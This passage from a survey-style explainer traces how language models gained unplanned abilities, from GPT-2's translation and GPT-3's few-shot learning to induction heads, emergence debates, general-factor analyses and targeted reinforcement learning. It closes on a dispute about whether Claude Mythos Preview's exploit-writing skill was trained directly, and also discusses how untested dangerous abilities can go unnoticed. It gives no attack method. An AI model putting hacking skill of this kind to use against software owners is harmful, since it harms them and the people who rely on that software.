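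Translation was the strangest result, because GPT-2's developers had deliberately removed pages in other languages from its training text. When they checked, they found about 10 megabytes of French left in 40 gigabytes of text. The standard score for translation, BLEU, measures how closely the wording matches human translations, on a scale up to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, which surprised the team even though it was far below the 33.5 of the best system that had learned without paired translations. It scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than swapping each word using a dictionary. The developers had not planned for GPT-2 to translate, and had if anything made it less likely by removing those pages as part of routine cleaning.

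On the 273 Winograd schemas, GPT-2 got 70.7% right, about seven points above the previous best. The gain amounts to about 19 sentences, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The team called GPT-2's performance without task training "far from use-able" for practical purposes.

### GPT-3: tasks set by example

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept nearly the same design but made the model more than a hundred times larger. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web.

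People usually gave the model a task by putting examples in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new case to complete. For translation, the prompt listed French sentences with their English versions, then ended with a French sentence alone. The model's weights did not change. Picking up a task from the prompt is called in-context learning, and researchers still argue about how it works. Anyone who could type could now set up a new task with a page or two of text.

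The table compares GPT-3 with GPT-2 and with the best specialised systems that Brown and colleagues cited.

| Task | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 with examples (2020) | Best specialised system cited in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 55 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| French to English | 11.5 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French | 5 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
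| Winograd schemas | 70.7% | 88.6% | 90.1% |

GPT-3 beat the specialist only at translating into English, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the specialist's 35.0 was not the actual record. GPT-3 was much weaker at translating out of English, presumably because 93% of its training text was English. But one set of weights produced every score in the GPT-3 column, while each specialist in the last column was trained separately for its task.

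Arithmetic is a cleaner case because the team could generate new problems. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. It solved about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones. That is less accurate than a pocket calculator, but nobody designed GPT-3 to add. GPT-3 might have seen the answers in training, so the team searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written in two common ways, and found 17. Some of the wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which is an error in calculation rather than memory. A smaller version of GPT-3, with 13 billion weights and the same training data, got even two-digit sums right only about half the time.

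Some tests gave GPT-3 tasks it could hardly have seen before. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model wrote a sentence in which people "screeghed at each other" and then went out for ice cream. It could often recover a word that had random punctuation inserted between its letters, but almost never one spelled backwards.

GPT-3's failures were hard to predict from its successes. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it had trouble with questions like whether cheese will melt in the fridge. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0, but the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. So in 2020, anyone who needed the best possible performance at one ability still had reason to train for it separately.

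### What the Winograd scores did not show

By 2020, machines scored nearly as well as people on the schemas, but for several reasons few researchers concluded that the machines had acquired common sense.

One concern was that the Winograd schemas were on the internet. Brown and colleagues found 132 of them in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format from the test. This probably mattered less than it sounds, as GPT-3's score was only 2.6% lower on the schemas with no detected overlap. GPT-2 had scored 70.7% with almost no such help. OpenAI found that eight schemas really overlapped with GPT-2's training data, and only one of those overlaps gave away the answer.

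Some schemas were also easier than their designers had intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. People write about removing trees and repairing roofs, so a program can get both versions right by word association. Paul Trichelair and colleagues raised this problem in *On the Evaluation of Common-Sense Reasoning in Natural Language Understanding* (2018), a paper that the GPT-2 team recommended to anyone interpreting their result. Trichelair's team also swapped the two candidates wherever the sentence still made sense, and found that language models at the time often didn't change their answers to match.

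A larger test called WinoGrande was meant to fix this by filtering out sentences that could be solved through word associations. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on it, compared with 88.6% on the original schemas, which suggests that some of its earlier success came from shortcuts. People scored 94.0% on WinoGrande. GPT-4 later narrowed the gap, with OpenAI reporting a score of 87.5% in 2023.

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the test's creators, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which accepted that machines had beaten the test but held that common-sense reasoning was still unsolved. On this view, Levesque and his colleagues had been wrong about what the test required. That seems at least partly right, because the test rested on an argument that nothing simpler than common-sense reasoning would work, and simpler methods did work on some of it.

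The critics' case gives much less support to the assumption that each ability must be engineered separately. However GPT-3 worked out the sentences about trophies and suitcases, nobody had built it a component for pronouns. It got nearly nine in ten schemas right without any of the hand-entered facts, such as facts about containers, that Lenat had thought necessary. The same weights could also translate French.

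### Two readings of what had happened

A month after GPT-2 appeared, the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that the main lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that use more computation eventually work best. In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes it once computers get cheaper. He called the lesson bitter because researchers prefer the approach that loses. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

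Sutton didn't discuss language models, but GPT-3 looked like a confirmation. One dispute at the time concerned LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Doubling the size of a model had recently gained only 1.5%, and some researchers concluded that adding more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the record from 68.0% to 86.4%. (About half of the gain came from showing it examples of the format. Without them it scored 76.2%.)

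Rodney Brooks, who had expected dangerous AI to take centuries of work, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that successful systems still took a great deal of human ingenuity, for example in designing networks suited to images and assembling the data. The language experiments partly support him. When the GPT-1 team replaced their transformer with an older recurrent network, the average score fell from 74.7 to 69.1, about a third of the drop from skipping pretraining. The transformer was designed for sequences in general, so it helped with all the tasks at once. Brooks was right that systems still needed engineering, but most of it was no longer specific to one ability.

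In August 2021, Stanford's Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred co-authors gave the new kind of system a name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, usually without human labels, and people can adapt it to a wide range of tasks. BERT and GPT-3 are both examples.

The Stanford report identified two features of these models. The first is emergence, meaning that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone explicitly constructing it. Its main example was in-context learning, since nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to learn from prompts. The second is homogenization, meaning that many applications come to depend on the same few models. An improvement or a flaw in a shared model can therefore affect all of them, whereas a bad rule for analysing French questions in FIDJI affected only FIDJI.

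Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, objected to the name "foundation models". He called them castles in the air because their language had no connection to seeing or handling anything. This was a fair criticism of GPT-3, which had trained only on text, and Brown and colleagues had listed the same weakness. But Malik was questioning how well the model understood its many subjects, and no longer whether one model could cover them.

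### One model, forty-four occupations

The tests of 2020 look modest beside OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which gave models pieces of real work from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, mechanical engineering and film editing. Experienced professionals wrote the assignments, and others from the same occupation compared each model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, from the AI company Anthropic, did best in the first round, matching or beating the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

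Pretraining was only partly responsible for these results, because both models had also been through extensive post-training, including the reinforcement learning that developers have relied on heavily since 2024. Still, each company used the same weights for all 44 occupations, including nursing and law, instead of building a separate model for each.

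## Why does predicting text produce abilities nobody trained for?

When OpenAI trained GPT-3, the training program scored it only on how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The program never checked whether a sum or a translation was correct. GPT-3 still learned to add and translate, because a model that can do both predicts text better.

### What the training program measures

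For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the model's score is its loss:

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token at position i, given all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over every position. A token the model was certain of has p = 1 and adds nothing to the loss. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.1 adds 2.30. After each batch of text, the training algorithm works out for every weight whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the loss, and changes it accordingly.

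A model can predict many tokens from spelling, grammar and common phrases, but some tokens require more than that. The table gives three examples, each with the loss for a model that can predict what kind of token comes next but not which one.

| Text so far | Next token | A model without the ability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2534 + 7261 = | 9 | guesses evenly among nine possible first digits | 2.20 |
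| The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence. The people who feared violence were the | councilmen | guesses evenly between the two groups | 0.69 |
| The French word for "bread" is | pain | guesses evenly among 1,000 common French nouns | 6.91 |

A model that can add, work out who "they" refers to, and translate might give the correct token in each case a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. The training algorithm therefore tends to keep changes to the weights that make the model slightly better at any of these tasks.

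*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses addition as an example of a task where memorizing answers becomes very inefficient as the numbers get larger. There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers. Most of those sums are probably nowhere on the web, but a network that has learned a procedure for adding can handle all of them.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) use Terry Winograd's sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" to connect a model's prediction loss to understanding. Ordinary text rarely spells out who feared violence. But a model that misreads "they" will often mispredict the words that follow, for example if the next paragraph describes what the frightened people did.

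It may seem odd that large gains in ability come with small changes in the loss. Arora and Goyal explain this using a formula that other researchers had fitted to a family of models called Chinchilla:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and L is now the average loss per token. The 1.61 is there because even a perfect model couldn't know exactly which word a writer will choose. With 10 billion weights and 200 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.05. Multiplying both by ten lowers it by only 11%, to 1.83. But the avoidable part of the loss, which is everything above 1.61 and includes the effect of the model's misunderstandings, falls by half, from 0.44 to 0.22.

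### How a model picks up a task from its prompt

In-context learning is harder to explain than addition because the model gets better at a task while its weights stay the same. One explanation involves attention heads, the transformer components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied a kind they call an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

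Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", and the model has just reached another "Mrs". Two heads in different layers work together:

1. A head in an earlier layer has marked each token with the one before it, so "Dursley" carries the information that it came after "Mrs".
2. The induction head searches for a token that came after "Mrs", finds "Dursley", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

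This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never appeared together in training. A looser version, which also matches similar tokens, could continue a list of worked examples.

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models during training. They measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this gap jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads, which find an earlier use of the current token and predict the token that followed it, formed in the same period. The models also got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in *Harry Potter*, because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

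One-layer models can't chain two heads together, and they never showed the jump. When the team changed the design so that a single head could use information about the previous token, one-layer models showed the jump too. In the simplest small models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

For large models, the evidence in 2022 was mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance at predicting patterns in made-up sequences, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But these models are still small, and predicting made-up sequences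 is close to the copying that defines an induction head. It is less clear how much a large model's ability to follow a complicated prompt depends on induction heads.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, ask what a language model infers from the examples in its prompt. One prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the continuation.

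Their explanation is that documents are consistent. A short biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that works out what kind of document it has will predict the rest better. Xie and colleagues call this hidden pattern a concept. Given a prompt, the model in effect weighs up the possible concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

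Suppose there are only two concepts, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation", which start out equally likely, and an example like "Albert Einstein was German" is four times as probable under the nationality concept. After one such example the odds are 4 to 1, and after two they are 16 to 1, so the nationality concept has a probability of about 94%. The examples change the model's prediction without changing its weights.

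Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples this process gives the best possible prediction, if each example provides enough evidence to outweigh the prompt's strange format. Few documents, for example, go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that the documents come from a simple statistical process rather than from people. Small networks trained on such artificial documents did learn in context, including recurrent networks, which do so without attention heads. Larger networks learned in context better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

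The two accounts are compatible, since induction heads could be one way for a transformer to carry out the inference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) later extended the Bayesian account to large models of the kind people use.

### Why abilities share parts

In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that both copied random sequences and helped with translation. They gave the model an English sentence followed by its French and German versions. As the model went through the translations, this head attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next, even where the word order differed. A system like FIDJI would have had separate modules for copying and translating, but here the two tasks shared a component.

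Olsson and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may represent an English word and its French equivalent in the same way. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists "language-agnostic neurons", units that aren't tied to one language, among the structures researchers have reported. If much of what a model learns from English also works for French, that may partly explain why GPT-2 could translate a little after training on so little French.

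Michaud and colleagues suppose that what a model learns comes in small indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure, such as continuing a numbered list. Some quanta help predict far more tokens than others, and models learn roughly the most useful ones first. If the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after the model has learned n of them, its avoidable loss is proportional to 1/n^α. The loss therefore falls smoothly, even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

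They tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a long string was odd or even. The network learned most subtasks suddenly, generally starting with the common ones, while its average loss fell smoothly.

The results for real language were less clear. For most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than one. This could mean that predicting them takes several quanta, or that there are no quanta and learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say the assumption of discrete pieces is probably their riskiest. A later paper, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), derives a similar distribution of subtasks, but in its theory networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

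Michaud and colleagues compare their quanta to the agents in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. In a language model, though, training produces the parts, and many tasks can use the same part.

Arora and Goyal study texts that require several skills at once. To understand the sentence about the councilmen, a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to, follow the word "because", and know something about permits and demonstrations. Arora and Goyal assume that texts combine skills more or less at random, and that the avoidable loss closely tracks a model's misunderstandings. Under these assumptions, they prove that when the avoidable loss halves, the model becomes at least as good at pairs of skills as it previously was at single ones. By the Chinchilla formula, halving the avoidable loss takes about ten times as many weights and ten times as much data. Another tenfold increase in both makes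 the model at least as good at groups of four skills as it originally was at single ones.

If there are 10,000 skills, there are about 50 million pairs and over 400 trillion groups of four. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which can't have included more than a tiny fraction of those groups. A model that is competent at even a tenth of them must be able to combine skills in ways that don't appear in its training data. This makes it harder to rule out an ability by checking that the training data has no examples of it, since the data may still contain all the component skills.

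The theory doesn't identify any of these skills or show that real text mixes them randomly enough for the proof to apply. It also can't predict how fast a model improves within one subject, such as finance or mathematics.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and those with 13 billion or more did much better. Another example was judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 could not do this, and Brown and colleagues had suspected that its design was the problem. But Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion weights, did better than chance.

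These results worried people who work on AI safety, because a larger model might suddenly have a dangerous ability that its predecessor had shown no sign of.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

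| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Between 0.80 and 0.95, the model gets less than a fifth better at single tokens and more than five times better at whole answers. At 0.50 it gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test with 100 questions it would probably score zero and seem to have no ability at all. (Mistakes aren't really independent, but the approximation gives curves much like the published ones.)

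Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance at multiplication and addition improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The team also created a jump in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable scoring cutoff.

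An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI suggested that the paper might end the worry about emergence. The paper itself is more careful, and says that models may well have emergent abilities. The two sides also disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, and had found such progress in six tasks. They added that nobody can tell from this when the strict score will rise sharply.

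Strict scores often matter in practice, too. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. An ability that is useful only when every step is right can become useful suddenly, even though the model has been improving steadily.

Recent experiments have found jumps that smoother scoring does not remove. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. They then tested the models on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add these numbers and a group that couldn't, with few in between. The split remained when the team used a continuous measure of error. As models got larger, the chance of being in the successful group rose gradually.

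Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model with 0.5 billion weights. They reset its last layer 80 times with different random values, then retrained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. A model three times as large learned the format every time. This complicates both sides' views, because the jumps are real but do not happen at a fixed size. Someone who trains only one model of each size may mistake a rising chance of success for a sudden jump in ability.

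Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model during such jumps. They used published models with 14 to 410 million weights, each trained from ten random starts. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability of the right token stayed low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, at a different time for each start. The researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the model saved just after the jump into the one saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the jump reflected a change inside the model, not only in its score.

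A smooth average loss can also hide jumps in learning. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a network to add three-digit numbers and separated its loss by example and by direction of change in the weights. This let them identify when the network learned to carry a digit, which they could not do from the ordinary loss curves.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps in ability but not all, and that researchers still can't generally tell which jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. Much of the clearest evidence for real jumps comes from small models and simple tasks, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times.

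### Unplanned abilities and abrupt ones

People use "emergent" to mean either unplanned or abrupt. An ability is unplanned if nobody set out to build it, and abrupt if it goes from absent to present over a small change in model size or training. Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford meant unplanned, while Wei and colleagues and their critics mostly argued about abruptness. GPT-2's French was unplanned but, as far as anyone knows, not abrupt. An ability can also be both planned and abrupt, like the multiple-choice answering that Zhao and colleagues trained for.

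Schaeffer and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that abilities appear abruptly, but they did not argue that anyone had planned them. That matters for safety because steady improvement gives a warning only if someone is measuring it. Developers can forecast a model's skill at arithmetic because they have arithmetic tests and scores from smaller models. A dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for can improve steadily through several generations of models and still come as a surprise. Wei and colleagues made a similar point about tasks set by prompting, writing that "we likely do not know the full scope" of what models can do.

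Testing can also miss an ability that a model already has. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning brought out abilities that smaller models had but could not otherwise use. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers haven't found a way to elicit it.

If all abilities were gradual, developers would at least have time to react, but only once they knew what to measure.

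### What prediction doesn't teach

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its data, whether or not the data is right. If people usually complete a sentence with a popular myth, the model lowers its loss by predicting the myth. This can limit the benefits of making models larger. Wei and colleagues report that even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on TruthfulQA, a test whose designers chose questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong.

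An ability also has to improve predictions often enough for a model to learn it. Michaud and colleagues argue that a skill that helps with one token in a billion reduces the average loss very little, so a model learns it late or never. The model may first learn a crude shortcut that works almost as well. GPT-2, for example, often answered "who" questions with any name from the passage.

In principle, researchers could forecast when a model will learn a skill by estimating how often that skill would help predict the training text, as Michaud and colleagues propose. Nobody can yet do this for a skill like planning a cyberattack, which probably draws on many smaller skills that each appear in harmless text. Even for a known ability, the model size at which it appears can change, because better data can produce it in a smaller model. No existing theory lets researchers use a description of a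 training run to list what the finished model will be able to do.

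## How much of today's ability is general, and how much comes from targeted training?

If abilities share parts inside a model, then a model that is good at one task should usually be good at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" was responsible. Researchers have now repeated his analysis with AI models.

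### One number for many tests

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and history. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies. Every test correlated positively with every other, and the average correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that scores on one test perfectly predict scores on another. Among people, the average is usually 0.45 to 0.50.

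The next step is to see how much of the variation a single number per model can capture. A common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. If there are k tests, and every pair has the same correlation r, this sum is just the average score (once every test is on the same scale). Its share of the total variation is

(1 + (k − 1)·r) / k

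With 12 tests, a general factor explains about 75% of the variation if r = 0.73, and about 50% if r = 0.45, as in people. Ilić and Gignac used a stricter method that set aside whatever only the reading and knowledge tests had in common, and still attributed 66% of the variation to a general factor. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because nine of the 12 tests came from a single collection of exam questions.

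Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 pretrained models that had not been post-trained. Across eight benchmarks, the largest component captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the largest three captured about 97%. Within each family of models (a developer's small, medium and large versions), the largest component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Ruan and colleagues also accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that take a series of actions, using only simple benchmark scores and data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, so whatever the simple tests measured also mattered for the harder tasks.

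The research group Epoch AI relies on the same regularity for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so a computer can estimate all these numbers together. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

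Epoch AI found that models' scores on two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, were only slightly more correlated than their scores on benchmarks of different kinds, such as a mathematics test and a coding test. The median correlations were 0.79 and 0.68, respectively. If mathematics and coding were separate abilities, the difference should be much larger.

Other researchers have found more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies disagree largely because they sample different models at different times.

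*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks the general component over time on the same four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The component was strongest in 2023 and early 2024. It weakened after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second factor may have appeared, separating problems that need a long search from those that mostly need recall.

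| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share captured by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's last row is based on four models, far too few to establish a trend. With only four benchmarks, the largest component would capture at least 25% of the variation even if the scores were uncorrelated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. So the general factor is still large, whether or not it has shrunk.

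### Why correlated scores don't settle the question

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI explains that a large general factor doesn't show that abilities come as a package, because benchmark scores would look much the same in two different worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, a model has many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

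Hospitals are a good comparison. A large hospital tends to have both a good maternity ward and a good burns unit because it can afford both. But delivering babies doesn't help anyone treat burns, and the hospital could close either one without making the other worse.

The same thing can happen with models. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the developer's total budget and one specific to the test. If budgets account for three-quarters of the variation on each test, the tests will correlate at 0.75, even if nothing a model learns for one test helps it with another. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of about that size.

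Release dates have a similar effect. GPT-2 is worse than a 2025 model at practically everything, so almost any two benchmarks that include both models will rank them in the same order. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

The general component captured about half of the variation in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI also looked at what remained. The next component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

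Even if a general ability underlies models' scores, a correlation across models would not show that abilities are inseparable within one model. People's mental abilities correlate too, yet a stroke can take away much of a person's speech and leave their arithmetic intact. Comparing the scores of finished models also can't show what would happen if a developer left a subject out of training. Finding that out requires training a model on one subject and measuring how its abilities in others change.

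### The return of dedicated work

Developers now do a lot of training on particular subjects, mostly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This requires environments, each consisting of a task, a place to work on it (such as an isolated computer with some files) and a program that checks the result.

In a common version of the method, the model tries the same task several times. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails, and the training algorithm compares each reward with the average:

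advantage = reward − average reward

If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. The algorithm changes the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. Because a model has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can help, developers usually start from a capable pretrained model and often show it some worked examples first.

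Someone has to build each environment, and Epoch AI reports that developers are investing heavily in specialised data, including environments for particular industries. This is partly how people worked on FIDJI, with separate effort for each subject. But all the training now changes one set of weights, so work on one subject can help or harm the others.

General progress has also been fast during the period of heavy reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress on its index accelerated in April 2024, with the best score rising almost twice as fast over the next two years as over the previous two. It also reports that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This could be because training on mathematics and code improves other abilities too, or because developers have been training models directly on a wide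 range of tasks.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following ordinary instructions. Most models that had become good at mathematics had gained little elsewhere.

The team then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at other subjects, while copies that learned through reinforcement learning improved at mathematics and, to some extent, at other subjects. Imitation changed the model's internal workings and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did, which may be why it did more damage. So whether mathematics training helps with other subjects depends a lot on the training method, not just on how much those subjects have in common with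 mathematics.

How much a model needs targeted training also depends on the subject. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six areas. Models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when the reinforcement learning used problems from other areas. They improved little at logic puzzles, simulation or questions about tables without training in that area. The researchers attribute this to pretraining data, which includes plenty of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three.

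One reason for this pattern could be that reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable at things it could already do sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues found evidence for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but when the team allowed many attempts per problem, the original models solved at least as many. These experiments used fairly small models and modest amounts of training, so they don't rule out that larger efforts could teach a model something new.

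Training on one subject helps with others, but unevenly, and mostly where the model has already learned the basics in pretraining, so the evidence doesn't exactly fit either of Epoch AI's two worlds. This makes it important for safety to know which dangerous abilities improve with training on harmless subjects. Hacking is a likely candidate, because it draws on programming and the web has a lot of text about software flaws. It is also the subject of a dispute about one of the most capable models of 2026.

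### Where did Mythos Preview's hacking skill come from?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it released only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic's testers found.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is a working way to misuse it. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a number of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then fixed. When testers asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for these vulnerabilities, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits.

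Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. They say the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and that these also made the model better at fixing vulnerabilities. If they are right, this is a clear example of a dangerous ability that nobody set out to build.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects otherwise. He thinks most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning directly on cyberattacks, which Anthropic may have made a serious part of its training for the first time. He calls this highly speculative and says he has no inside information. He gives several reasons:

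- Hacking suits this kind of training almost perfectly. There is a vast amount of software to practise on, and it is much easier to check whether an attack worked than to invent one.
- Anthropic already had most of the equipment. It had built environments for training coding agents, and its safety staff regularly tested models' hacking skills.
- The model improved most at hacking, substantially at software engineering and less in most other areas. In Millidge's experience, a spike in one ability usually comes from targeted training, whereas a larger pretraining run brings smaller gains across the board.

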